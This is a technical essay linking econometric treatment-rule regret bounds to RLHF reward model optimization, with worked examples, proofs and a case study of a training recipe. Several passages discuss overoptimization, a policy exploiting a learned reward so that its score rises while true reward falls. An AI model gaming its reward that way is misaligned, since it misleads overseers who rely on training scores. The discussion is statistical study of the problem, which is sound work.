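# Regret guarantees from econometric policy learning applied to reward model optimization

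## Treatment rules, reward models and regret

Policy learning, a branch of econometrics and statistics, uses records of past treatments to choose a rule for assigning future ones, such as which job applicants to train or which patients to refer for surgery. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and an algorithm adjusts the language model toward responses that the second model scores highly.

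Econometric policy learning and reward model optimization both use data collected under one policy to choose another. A policy is a rule that maps a person's characteristics to a treatment, or a prompt to a probability distribution over responses. The new policy's success depends on the true outcome, which nobody can observe for that policy while choosing it. Econometricians have proved upper bounds on regret, which is how much worse the chosen policy does than the best available one. Their theorems rely on assumptions that a randomized experiment meets almost by construction but an RLHF run may not. These assumptions are easiest to see when there are only two treatments.

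### Choosing who gets job training

In the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, an American experiment, researchers randomized which applicants could receive training, job-search help and other services over 18 months, and tracked their earnings over 30 months. In *Who should be treated?*, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017) used the records of 11,204 adults to work out who should be eligible for these services.

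Each applicant has covariates X, the characteristics on which a rule may depend. Here they are years of education and earnings in the previous year. The treatment D is 1 if the applicant is eligible and 0 otherwise. Each applicant also has two potential outcomes, Y(1) and Y(0), which are the earnings they would have with and without eligibility. The data contain only one of the two for each applicant.

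The propensity score e(x) is the probability that an applicant with characteristics x receives the treatment. In this sample it was two thirds for everyone. The records are usable under two assumptions, unconfoundedness and overlap. Unconfoundedness means that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes among people with the same covariates, which randomization ensures. Overlap means that, for some fixed κ above zero, e(x) stays between κ and 1 − κ for every x; here κ can be one third. If overlap failed, the data would contain no treated earnings, or no untreated ones, for some kind of applicant, and any statement about the effect of training on them would be a guess.

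With both assumptions in place, an analyst can evaluate a rule that nobody has ever used. The analyst takes the applicants whose actual treatment happens to agree with the rule and weights each by one over the probability of that treatment (3/2 for the treated, 3 for the untreated). The result estimates the rule's value, the average outcome if officials applied the rule π to the whole population:

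V(π) = E[ Y(π(X)) ]

Officials seldom want just any rule. They want one that is legal, affordable and simple enough to administer, so they fix a class Π of candidates and the analyst picks one of them, π̂, from the data. Its regret is the value of the best rule in the class minus its own value:

R(π̂) = max over π in Π of V(π) − V(π̂)

Suppose that training raises the earnings of people without a high-school diploma by $2,000 and lowers the earnings of people with one by $500, and that half the applicants have a diploma. Training everybody gains an average of $750 per applicant, while training only those without a diploma gains $1,000, so training everybody has a regret of $250. If the law forbids treating the two groups differently, the policy class contains only training everybody and training nobody, and training everybody has zero regret. A low regret bound therefore shows only that a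 policy does nearly as well as the best policy in the class, or as a named comparator policy.

In the real data, Kitagawa and Tetenov estimated that making everyone eligible raised earnings by $1,157 per person. They then searched all rules that compare a weighted sum of education and prior earnings with a threshold. The rule with the highest estimated value covered 90% of applicants, with an estimated gain of $1,408 per person. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, from $513 to $1,801 for universal eligibility and from $592 to $2,225 for the selected rule, so the apparent $251 improvement could easily be noise. More generally, choosing the rule with the highest estimate tends to select one whose estimate is too high, and regret depends on the rule's true value.

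They also tried the more familiar method of fitting an outcome regression, which predicts earnings from covariates and treatment, and treating everyone predicted to gain. A linear regression predicted gains for everybody, with larger gains for people with higher prior earnings, whereas the threshold rule with the highest estimated value favoured people with low prior earnings. If the regression has the wrong functional form, a policy built on it can stay suboptimal even in large samples. This matters for standard RLHF, which also fits a model of the outcome and then optimizes against it.

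### The RLHF pipeline

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual pipeline into three phases. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained language model on good example answers. The resulting model is used as the reference model, π_ref.

In the second phase the reference model produces two responses, a and b, to each prompt x, and a human labeler marks the better one. To get from these labels to a score, practitioners assume that every response has a true reward r(x, a), which nobody observes, and that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model:

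P(a preferred to b, given x) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With equal rewards each response wins half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The reward model r̂ is the function, within some family such as neural networks with a single numerical output, that makes the observed labels most likely. Writing a⁺ for the preferred response in a pair and a⁻ for the other, it maximizes

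Σ log σ( r(x, a⁺) − r(x, a⁻) )

summed over the labelled pairs. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the text, this is a logistic regression on differences in features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. Real pipelines vary the recipe. For InstructGPT, an early language model trained this way, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt.

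The labels determine only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt would not change any preference probability. It would not change regret either, because regret is the difference between the values of two policies, and the shift raises the value of every policy by the same amount.

The third phase optimizes the language model. The standard objective is

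maximize over π: E[ r̂(x, a) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ) ]

Both averages take prompts from the prompt distribution and responses from π, the policy under training. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the reference model, and the coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve variety in its output.

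Most accounts of how to optimize this objective focus on two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses from the current policy, scores each with the reward model minus the penalty, and makes high-scoring responses more likely in small, clipped steps. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy directly to the labels, without a separate reward model. It uses the objective's exact solution, which relates each reward to the ratio π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x), and substitutes that ratio into the Bradley-Terry model.

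That exact solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r̂(x, a)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. For example, a prompt might have two possible responses, a plain one that the reference model gives with probability 0.9 and a showy one that it gives with probability 0.1. If the reward model scores the showy response higher by 1, the optimal policy gives that response with probability 0.23 when β = 1 and 0.86 when β = 0.25. If the showy response is truly worse by 1, training at β = 0.25 raises the average score by 0.76 and lowers the average true reward by the same amount, but the scores logged during training show only the rise.

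Overoptimization is a fall in true reward while the reward model's score keeps rising. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from ordinary overfitting and call it a causal or counterfactual phenomenon, because the labelled data do not cover every alternative and the policy's effect on true reward cannot be read directly from them. An econometrician would recognize both this problem and the form of the guarantee. Huang and colleagues treat each prompt as an independent case and the whole response as one action, define V(π) as the average true reward r(x, a) under π, and ask for small regret V(π′) − V(π̂) against a comparator policy π′. Neither the fitted reward nor the penalty appears in this difference, so a run can solve its training objective perfectly and still have large regret.

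### How far the terms match

Most of the vocabulary translates term by term.

| Econometrics | RLHF | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariates X | Prompt x | Close |
| Treatment D | Response a | Loose: two options against all possible texts |
| Treatment rule | Language model | Close, though a language model draws its response at random |
| Propensity score | Reference model's probability for a response | Close if the reference model wrote the labelled responses |
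| Outcome Y | Preference label | Loose: the label compares two responses |
| Outcome regression | Reward model r̂ | Partial: only differences in reward have meaning |
| Value | Average true reward | Close |
| Regret against the best rule in a class | Regret against a comparator policy | Close |

An RLHF team that sampled the labelled responses from its own reference model can compute each response's probability, or propensity score. In most observational studies, researchers have to estimate it, as when a labor economist uses administrative records to estimate who was likely to get training. The RLHF team loses this advantage when it reuses a public preference dataset generated by another model. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fitting a stand-in reference model to the preferred responses. The stand-in's probabilities are estimates, and they describe the preferred responses,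 which are a selected part of what the original model wrote.

The outcome poses a problem because nobody records the reward of a response. The job-training analysis could average earnings directly to get a value, since each earnings figure measures the result of one treatment for one person. A preference label depends on two responses at once, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, define the treatment as the prompt together with both responses, and the potential outcome as the label a person would give to that combination. This definition matches how the data arise, but a deployed model gives only one response, and its value is an average of rewards. The labels therefore have to be converted into rewards, which the Bradley-Terry model does by assumption.

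The set of treatments is a bigger problem, because it is too large for overlap to hold in any useful form. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments from which a language model builds text), there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. Probabilities sum to one, so no reference model can give every response a probability above about 10^(−470), and a bound that worsens as κ shrinks is useless when κ is that small. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add that preference datasets contain a tiny share of the possible prompt-response pairs, often with at most one person scoring each. They assume that rewards depend on a limited set of underlying features, such as tone, length or factual accuracy, and require overlap among combinations of features instead of among texts. This is reasonable, but it requires that the features are the right ones and that they vary separately in the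 data. Another approach is to ask only whether the data cover the responses that a particular policy would give, which coverage coefficients measure.

Two fields can use matching terms without sharing the same assumptions. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the propensity score is the same mathematical object as the probability, in reinforcement learning, that the data-collecting policy chose an action, but that a causal interpretation still requires separate assumptions about how the data arose.

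### From treatment choice to RLHF theory

The econometric line of work began when Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, proposed judging a treatment rule by its maximum regret over the possible states of the world. He studied rules that group people by their covariates and give each group the treatment that worked best for it in a randomized experiment, and he derived a closed-form bound on the rules' regret. The bound shows when a sample is large enough to justify dividing people into smaller groups.

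*Who Should Be Treated?* (Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2018), the published version of the job-training paper, moved from fixed groups to general classes of rules. With a known propensity score, the rule with the highest estimated value has regret that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n in the number of people n, and no method can improve on that rate uniformly without further assumptions. *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2018), a draft of the article that *Econometrica* published in 2021 as "Policy Learning With Observational Data", obtained the 1/√n rate when the propensity score is unknown. It combined an outcome regression with estimated propensity scores so that moderate errors in each have a limited effect. Both results assume overlap and a class of rules with limited complexity.

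*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) brought the problem into RLHF theory in January 2023. It analyses a reward that is linear in d known features. With n comparisons, the fitted reward parameters approach the true ones at a rate of √(d/n), with error measured along the directions in which the labelled pairs differ. However, for any n above one, there are cases in which the policy that always gives the highest-scoring response loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward. More labels of the same kind do not fix this, because a response that rarely appears in the data can keep a badly wrong score even when the reward model fits well overall. In the same setting, a policy that marks down responses with little data behind them has regret of order √(d/n).

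That counterexample shows that an accurate reward model, in the usual statistical sense, is not enough for a regret guarantee. Its greedy policy has no KL penalty, so the result alone does not show that RLHF as practised will fail. For any particular run, it remains to be determined which assumptions of the econometric theorems fail and which responses the labelled data would have to cover to restore a guarantee.

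## How the regret bound for a learned treatment rule is proved

The econometric guarantees rest on an inequality. If an analyst picks the rule with the highest estimated value, that rule's regret is at most twice the largest error in the estimates. The inequality follows from algebra and holds for any data. Showing that the largest error is small requires the assumptions.

### Regret and estimation error

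Write V̂(π) for the estimated value of a rule π, π* for the best rule in the class Π, and π̂ for the rule in Π with the highest estimate. Adding and subtracting the two estimates splits the regret of π̂ into three terms:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [ V(π*) − V̂(π*) ] + [ V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂) ] + [ V̂(π̂) − V(π̂) ]

The left bracket is the error at the best rule, which is positive when the data understate that rule's value. The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no rule in the class has a higher estimate than π̂. The right bracket is the error at the learned rule, which is positive when the data overstate its value. Dropping the middle bracket and replacing each of the others with the largest error anywhere in the class gives

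R(π̂) ≤ 2 · max over π in Π of | V̂(π) − V(π) |

Tetenov (2017) gives this argument in a few lines of the lecture slides *Treatment choice with many covariate values*, and the proof of every bound below starts from it.

Suppose the best rule has a value of 10 and is estimated at 9.5, while a bad rule has a value of 4 and is estimated at 10.2. The analyst picks the bad rule, and the three brackets are 0.5, −0.7 and 6.2, which sum to a regret of 6. The analyst would still pick it if a thousand other rules, none with a value above 10, were estimated perfectly. The error at π* is the ordinary error of a sample average, because π* does not depend on the sample. But π̂ is chosen using the sample, and its estimated value tends to be too high. The usual way to control the error at π̂ is therefore to make the estimates accurate for all rules in the search simultaneously. The decomposition requires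 less than this, since underestimating a bad rule does no harm. Methods that rank policies by a lower bound on their value use this asymmetry, and some of them do not require overlap.

The proof also works when the optimizer doesn't find the exact maximum. If it stops at a rule whose estimate is within ψ of the highest, the middle bracket is at most ψ, and the regret bound grows by ψ.

### When the propensity score is known

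Kitagawa and Tetenov call the method they used on the job-training data empirical welfare maximization. In symbols, its weighted estimate of a rule's value is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ · 1{Dᵢ = π(Xᵢ)} / P(Dᵢ | Xᵢ)

The probability in the denominator is e(Xᵢ) for a treated person and 1 − e(Xᵢ) for an untreated one. If the propensity score is known and unconfoundedness and overlap hold, each term in the sum has expectation V(π), the true value. If outcomes lie in an interval of length M centred on zero, no term exceeds M/(2κ) in absolute value, where κ is the smallest probability of either treatment. The estimate for one fixed rule therefore has an error of order M/(κ√n).

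This can be extended to a simple class of rules, even though the class contains infinitely many, because most of them treat exactly the same people in the data as another rule does. For example, if n people all have different earnings, rules of the form "treat everyone who earned less than t last year" produce only n + 1 of the 2^n possible assignments of treatment. A standard bound on the largest error among N averages is of order √(log N / n), which shrinks toward zero as n grows if N is n + 1, but does not shrink if N is 2^n.

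The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its rules can divide in every possible way. The earnings thresholds have VC dimension 1, because they can treat or not treat any single person but can never treat only the higher earner of two. Rules that compare a weighted sum of p covariates with a threshold have VC dimension p + 1, so the linear rules that Kitagawa and Tetenov searched in the job-training data, which use two covariates, have VC dimension 3. Tetenov shows in a lemma that weighting the outcomes does not add to this complexity, so a standard inequality for classes of finite VC dimension applies to V̂.

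The resulting theorem assumes unconfoundedness, outcomes in an interval of length M, overlap with constant κ, and a class with finite VC dimension v. Under those conditions

expected regret ≤ C · (M/κ) · √(v/n)

where C is a universal constant. The bound holds at every sample size and for every distribution that meets the assumptions. It requires no model of how treatment effects vary with the covariates. In the job-training experiment κ was one third, so overlap contributed a factor of only 3.

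The bound depends on restricting the class of rules. Tetenov compares the theorem with a result that Stoye proved in 2009. If a covariate is continuous and every rule is allowed, the smallest achievable worst-case regret does not fall as the sample grows, because the best rule may treat people in a pattern too intricate for any finite sample to reveal. Kitagawa and Tetenov avoid this problem by measuring regret against the best rule in a restricted class.

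They also prove that for any procedure that turns the data into a rule, some distribution meeting the assumptions makes the expected regret at least about 0.03 · M · √(v/n), once n is at least 16v. To prove this, they imagine v types of people, each with a treatment effect of +γ or −γ decided by a fair coin. The data contain about n/v people of each type, so the estimated effect for a type has an error of order √(v/n). If γ is about that size, every procedure gets the sign wrong for a constant fraction of the types and loses γ on each.

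Many real problems are easier than this. Kitagawa and Tetenov obtain a regret of order (v/n)^(2/3) when the class contains the best of all possible rules and few people have a treatment effect near zero, meaning that the share with an effect smaller than t in size is at most proportional to t. For v = 10 and n = 10,000, that is 0.01, compared with 0.03 for the general rate, before constants.

This argument requires the true propensity score. If the analyst has to estimate the score, the error in the weights passes into V̂. When Kitagawa and Tetenov use an estimated propensity score, their regret bound shrinks only as fast as the error in the weights. If that error shrinks like n^(−1/4), so does the bound. With 10,000 people, this rate gives 0.1, while 1/√n gives 0.01. If they replace the weights with a fitted outcome regression, the regression's error limits the bound in the same way. They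 leave open whether a sharper analysis could avoid the slower rate.

### Doubly robust scores

Athey and Wager (2021), in *Policy Learning with Observational Data*, recover the faster rate by using both models together. Let m̂(x, d) be a fitted outcome regression, which predicts the outcome of a person with covariates x under treatment d, and let ê(x) be the estimated propensity score. Each person receives a score that estimates the effect of treating them:

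Γ̂ = m̂(X, 1) − m̂(X, 0) + [ (D − ê(X)) / ( ê(X)(1 − ê(X)) ) ] · ( Y − m̂(X, D) )

The difference m̂(X, 1) − m̂(X, 0) is the plug-in estimate, the treatment effect that the regression predicts. The other term in Γ̂ᵢ corrects this estimate by adding the regression's prediction error for that person, multiplied by 1/ê(X) if the person was treated and by −1/(1 − ê(X)) if not. The learned rule is the π in Π that maximizes the average of π(Xᵢ)Γ̂ᵢ, which estimates how much π gains over treating nobody.

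Take someone with predicted outcomes of 0.6 if treated and 0.5 if untreated, a propensity score of 0.8, and an actual outcome of 1. If this person was treated, the score is

0.1 + (1/0.8) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6

If the person was untreated, it is

0.1 − (1/0.2) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1 − 2.5 = −2.4

Only averages of scores are informative, since a score of −2.4 makes no sense as an estimate of one person's treatment effect when outcomes are 0 or 1. An untreated person with the same covariates and an outcome of 0 would score 2.6. If half of the untreated people with these covariates have an outcome of 1, as the regression predicts, their scores average 0.1, which is the predicted effect.

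The large swings come from the untreated person's weight, which is 5 because only one in five such people goes untreated. At a propensity score of 0.99, the weight would be 100 and the same person would score −49.9. If outcomes vary around their predictions with variance σ², the correction has variance σ²/(e(1 − e)), where e is the propensity score. This is 4σ² at e = 0.5, 6.25σ² at 0.8 and about 101σ² at 0.99. An analyst would need about 25 times as many people at 0.99 as at 0.5 for the same precision.

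The outcome regression cannot make up for poor overlap. In a simulation in *Balanced Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Kallus, 2017), only about 14 observations on average had a treatment that agreed with the policy being evaluated. Weighting by the true propensities gave a root-mean-squared error of 2.2, and adding the outcome regression raised it to 4.2. Raising every propensity below 0.05 to 0.05 cut these errors to 0.58 and 0.52. This clipping, which Kallus calls a stopgap, also changed the bias of the weighting-only estimate from almost zero to −0.49.

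What the combination does repair is moderate error in the two models. Suppose that the true average outcome of some group under treatment is 0.5 but the regression predicts 0.6, and that the true propensity is 0.75 but the estimate is 0.8. The regression alone is off by 0.1. Weighting alone gives 0.5 × 0.75/0.8, or 0.469, and is off by 0.031. The doubly robust estimate is 0.6 + (0.75/0.8) × (0.5 − 0.6), or 0.506, and is off by 0.006. In general its bias for this group is

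(m̂ − m)(ê − e) / ê

which is a product of the two errors. It vanishes if either model is right, hence the name "doubly robust". When both are slightly wrong, it is much smaller than either error.

### Cross-fitting and the product condition

The product formula assumes that the models were fitted to separate data. If the analyst fits a flexible regression to the same people it will score, the regression partly memorizes their outcomes. In the extreme case, it reproduces every outcome exactly, so the prediction errors are all zero, which makes the correction zero and removes the protection it provides.

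Cross-fitting prevents this by splitting the data. With 10,000 people and five folds, the analyst fits both models on 8,000 people, uses them to score the other 2,000, and repeats this for each fold, so that everyone's score comes from models fitted without their data. The analyst then uses all 10,000 scores to search for a rule. The theory requires only that the models be accurate, so they can be random forests, neural networks or anything else.

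Athey and Wager assume that the mean squared error of the outcome regression shrinks faster than n^(−a) and that of the weights faster than n^(−b), with a + b at least 1, so the product of the two root-mean-squared errors shrinks faster than 1/√n. This holds if both of these errors shrink slightly faster than n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 at 10,000 people, or if one shrinks more slowly and the other fast enough to compensate. If the propensity score is known, its error is zero and the outcome regression can converge arbitrarily slowly.

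Both models must converge to the truth at every covariate value. Double robustness in the usual sense requires only one correct model for the estimate for a fixed policy to converge. That estimate can therefore be consistent even when the regression is badly misspecified, but this theorem then no longer applies. For deep neural networks, Athey and Wager cite work by Farrell, Liang and Misra that proves the required rates under certain conditions. Otherwise, they say, analysts use such models hoping that they will be accurate in finite samples.

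The condition is still standard. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) replaces the value of a rule with a worst-case version and again assumes overlap and root-mean-squared error rates whose exponents sum to at least one half. However, the requirement can become stricter when the data record a different kind of outcome. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) bounds worst-case regret when the outcomes are ordered categories. Its error bound contains √(VC/n), the usual product of the propensity and outcome model errors, and a separate term for the square of the outcome model's error. Knowing the propensity score exactly would remove the product but leave the square, so in that setting good weights cannot make up for a poor outcome model. Preference labels also record only an ordering, and adapting doubly robust methods to them takes separate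 work.

### The Athey–Wager theorem

Theorem 1 of the *Econometrica* article assumes bounded weights, cross-fitted models that meet the product condition, and a class whose VC dimension grows more slowly than √n. It also needs treatment effects that stay within fixed limits and noise without heavy tails. In large samples it then gives

expected regret ≤ 60 · √( S* · VC(Π) / n )

S* is the variance of the true scores when used to evaluate the best rule in the class. An additional logarithmic factor equals one unless treatment effects are exceptionally large relative to the noise.

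The proof starts from scores built with the true outcome function and the true propensity score. Their average is an ordinary sample average, so the same kind of argument as before shows that its largest error over the class is of order √(VC(Π)/n). Athey and Wager then show that switching to the cross-fitted scores changes the estimated values by less than order 1/√n, for all rules simultaneously. To leading order, errors in the fitted models therefore matter no more when searching the whole class than when evaluating a single rule. They say it is far from obvious that other efficient estimators, such as weighting by an estimated propensity score, have this property. Finally, they show that the learned rule almost always has low regret, so only the variance at good rules matters, and this variance enters the bound through S*.

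The theorem allows an approximate search, provided the shortfall ψ shrinks faster than 1/√n. It also covers some designs that don't assume unconfoundedness and instead identify the effect with an instrument, a source of variation that affects the outcome only through the treatment. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of this literature, finds that the two results have the same leading dependence on complexity and sample size and differ mainly in how each paper identifies treatment effects.

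For a class with VC dimension 10 and 10,000 people, √(VC/n) is √0.001, or about 0.032. S* is close to 1 if each treatment has probability one half, the noise has variance 0.25, and treatment effects are small. The upper bound is then 60 × 0.032, or about 1.9, which is vacuous for an outcome between 0 and 1 because no rule can have a regret above 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take 3.6 million people. The result is also asymptotic and does not state how large n has to be, whereas the bound for known propensities holds at every n. The theorem is best used to learn how regret scales. The bound is proportional to √(VC/n), so it halves with four times the data and doubles with four times the VC dimension.

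A matching lower bound shows that this scaling cannot be improved in general. Athey and Wager consider problems in which treatment effects are of order 1/√n, about the size of the statistical error. For some distribution of the covariates, any method's worst-case expected regret is then at least 0.33 · √(S · VC(Π)/n) in large samples, where S is the average of σ²/(e(1 − e)). With the numbers above, this is about 0.01. The upper bound is about 180 times larger, but both bounds depend in the same way on n, VC dimension and overlap. Regret falls faster than the theorem states when effects are much larger than 1/√n, because it is then obvious whom to treat, or much smaller, because the choice is then unimportant.

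The two upper bounds depend on overlap differently. Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound contains M/κ, which depends on the people whose propensity scores are closest to 0 or 1, while Athey and Wager's contains S, which averages over everyone. Suppose that 1% of people have a propensity score of 0.01 and the rest 0.5, with outcomes between −1/2 and 1/2 and noise variance 0.25. Then M/κ is 100, while √S is about 1.1, because the small group with thin overlap barely affects the average. Athey and Wager also assume a fixed limit on the weights, but its size does not enter the leading term of their bound. Coverage coefficients for language models are averages too, like S.

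### Job training in California

Athey and Wager applied the method to Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a California programme that offered welfare recipients education and help with job search. Between 1988 and 1993 researchers randomized which registrants could join immediately, then tracked everyone's income for nine years. The analysis uses 19,170 people from four counties, with 28 covariates each, and the outcome is average quarterly income.

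Each of the four counties ran its own experiment. The share of people treated ranged from 50% to 86%, and the average income of untreated people ranged from $640 to $1,040 a quarter. Pooling the data and ignoring county therefore creates a confounded observational study, but one where the true propensity scores are available as a check. A simple comparison of treated and untreated people in the pooled data gave an average effect of $208 a quarter. The doubly robust estimate was $141 using the covariates and $146 using the true county propensities, with standard errors of $26 to $28. In this case, adjusting for the covariates removed nearly all of the confounding.

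They then looked for a rule worth using if treatment cost $140 a quarter, roughly its average benefit. At that price, treating everybody is worth about as much as treating nobody, so any gain has to come from choosing the right people. The candidate rules were decision trees with one or two levels of yes-or-no questions. The models for outcomes and propensities included race, ethnicity, age and gender to help remove confounding, but the trees could not use these variables. This is possible because the scores and the policy class can be chosen independently.

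To evaluate each method, they learned a rule on nine tenths of the data, scored it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this ten times. The table gives the results in dollars per person per quarter. Each figure is the value of a rule minus the value of the rule that makes the opposite decision for everyone, so the gain over assigning people by coin toss is half as large.

| Method | Evaluated with estimated propensities | Evaluated with true county propensities |
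|---|---|---|
| Treat if predicted effect exceeds cost | 77 | 63 |
| Weighting only, one-level tree | 65 | 48 |
| Weighting only, two-level tree | 43 | 29 |
| Doubly robust, one-level tree | 68 | 50 |
| Doubly robust, two-level tree | 91 | 80 |

The two-level tree with doubly robust scores did best, gaining about $40 a quarter more than assigning treatment by coin toss, by the more reliable measure. It did at least as well as the unrestricted rule that treats everyone whose predicted effect exceeds the cost. With weighting alone, adding a second level made the result worse, which is consistent with the noisier estimates being unable to support a search over a larger class of rules. But the standard errors are $26 in the first column and $28 in the second, so the ranking is suggestive at best. Evaluation with estimated propensities ranked the methods in the same order as evaluation with the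 true ones, but overstated how well each one did.

### Assumptions to carry to an RLHF run

Each step of the proof uses something that an RLHF run may lack. In the list below, a person corresponds to a prompt, and a treatment corresponds to a response.

1. The data are independent draws from the population where the policy will operate. If only the mix of covariates differs, Kitagawa and Tetenov keep the 1/√n rate by reweighting, provided that the ratio of the two densities is known and bounded. In RLHF, the labelled prompts should resemble those of deployed use, or the team should know how they differ.

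2. The recorded outcome is the quantity that V averages. Earnings meet this condition if officials want to raise earnings. Preference labels meet it only with the help of a model such as Bradley-Terry.

3. One person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome.

4. Treatment is independent of the potential outcomes, given the covariates. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* gives the counterexample of school programmes in which parents decide on enrolment, knowing things about their child that no dataset contains. Sampling responses from a model given only the prompt satisfies the condition. Filtering the responses afterwards by their quality can break it.

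5. Every treatment has at least probability κ for every kind of person, or, more generally, the weights are bounded. No useful κ exists for whole texts, so an RLHF guarantee needs a weaker condition on which responses the data cover.

6. Outcomes are bounded, or treatment effects are bounded and the noise has no heavy tails.

7. The propensity score is known, or the analyst cross-fits both models and the product of their errors shrinks faster than 1/√n. Standard RLHF optimizes a plug-in estimate with no correction term, so an error in the reward model enters the estimated value in full.

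8. The analyst fixes the class of policies in advance, and its VC dimension is small relative to n. This measure applies to a choice between two treatments, and bounds for many treatments need other measures of complexity.

9. The learned policy comes close to the highest estimated value in the class, with a shortfall that shrinks faster than 1/√n. RLHF maximizes estimated reward minus a KL penalty, so the middle bracket of the decomposition can be positive even after perfect optimization. It can be as large as β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref), the penalty that the best policy would have paid.

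## Describing the run and checking what its labels measure

The first step is to record who wrote the prompts, which models wrote the responses and who compared the responses. Whether an RLHF run meets the assumptions about random treatment and the recorded outcome depends on these facts.

### The Rufus-Air recipe

A team at Amazon trained the language model Rufus-Air from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public model with 106 billion parameters. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) document its eight training stages in unusual detail in *Rufus-Air*. RLHF comes last because a learned reward is easier to exploit than a unit test or a checked mathematical answer, and running it last gives the model less time to exploit the reward.

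The team collected no preference labels and used a public reward model instead. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the data behind that model. Together, the two papers give most of the facts needed.

| Item | RLHF stage of Rufus-Air |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 75,815 from HH-RLHF, a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Responses during training | Five per prompt from the current policy, with 768 prompts per batch |
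| Responses behind the reward model | Pairs from more than 40 public sources |
| Labellers | People for a small part, language models and earlier reward models for most |
| Labelled pairs | 26 million, selected from 40 million |
| Reward fit | Bradley-Terry, with an 8-billion-parameter model |
| Penalty | Linear in length, on positive scores only; no KL coefficient reported |
| Rounds | One, with a fixed reward model; the released model is iteration 29 |

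The optimizer was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

The entry for labellers summarizes a two-stage process. In the first stage, Liu and colleagues had people verify pairs under a written protocol. The annotators could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final judgement themselves. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples and concentrating on cases like those the current reward model got wrong. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs, during which the reward model was trained on the machine-labelled pairs and validated on the human-verified ones. The second stage extended the process to tens of millions of pairs with no further human labelling.

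The labelled responses came from many models, and the data predate Rufus-Air, so the team does not know the responses' propensity scores. Chang and colleagues chose GRPO over DPO so that the reward would act on the policy's own responses. However, the fixed reward model scores these new responses, so they add no information about true reward.

### What other developers disclose

Most developers publish less than this. Chang and colleagues complain that accounts of post-training often read like a system card and that the details a team would need are the least disclosed.

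NVIDIA is among the more open companies. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists three sources of preference data: the public dataset HelpSteer3, part of a dataset of votes from the Arena website, and synthetic safety data. NVIDIA used them to train a generative reward model, a language model that writes out a judgement, arguing that such models generalize better than Bradley-Terry ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses this data, compares every pair of responses sampled for a prompt, and adjusts the scores to favour shorter answers.

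Sometimes nobody compares the two responses. Slides for the RLHF Book, an online textbook, describe a recipe that labels the response from a 3-billion-parameter model "preferred" and the one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model "rejected". These labels measure which model wrote the text. They may still be useful for training, but would be hard to defend as measurements of anybody's preference.

Training recipes have also become harder to describe as a single run. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, by 2026 recipes that train many specialist models and merge them had replaced the InstructGPT sequence of fine-tuning, reward model and reinforcement learning. No single run optimizes the merged policy, so a description has to cover every run behind it. Also, not all runs optimize a model of preferences. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports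 five runs with no KL term, but its tool-use run, for example, rewards the model for the share of a task's required criteria it meets.

### What comparisons identify

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between two responses to a prompt equals the log odds that a labeller prefers the first to the second. The labels therefore determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an added constant. This constant does not affect regret, but it can affect training.

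The reward model used for Rufus-Air gives the preferred responses in HH-RLHF an average score of −4.2 and the rejected responses in the Arena data an average of 12.1. Chang and colleagues rightly warn against comparing such figures across datasets, but their length penalty applies only to responses with positive scores. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt would normally have no effect. Here it can have an effect, because raising scores from −4 to 6 turns the penalty on. The preference labels cannot determine which prompts should have a length penalty, so the sign of the score depends on how the reward model happens to generalize.

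The unit of reward comes from the link, the function that converts a difference in reward into a probability of preference. In the Bradley-Terry model, the link is logistic. If one label in five is a coin toss because the labeller was not paying attention, then for a true gap of 1, the share of labels that favour the better response falls from 73% to 68%. The fitted gap falls to 0.78, although the responses are no closer in quality. The meaning of a 0.1 regret in reward and the strength of a KL penalty with a given β therefore both depend on how consistent the labellers were, whereas a regret of $100 in earnings means the same thing in any experiment.

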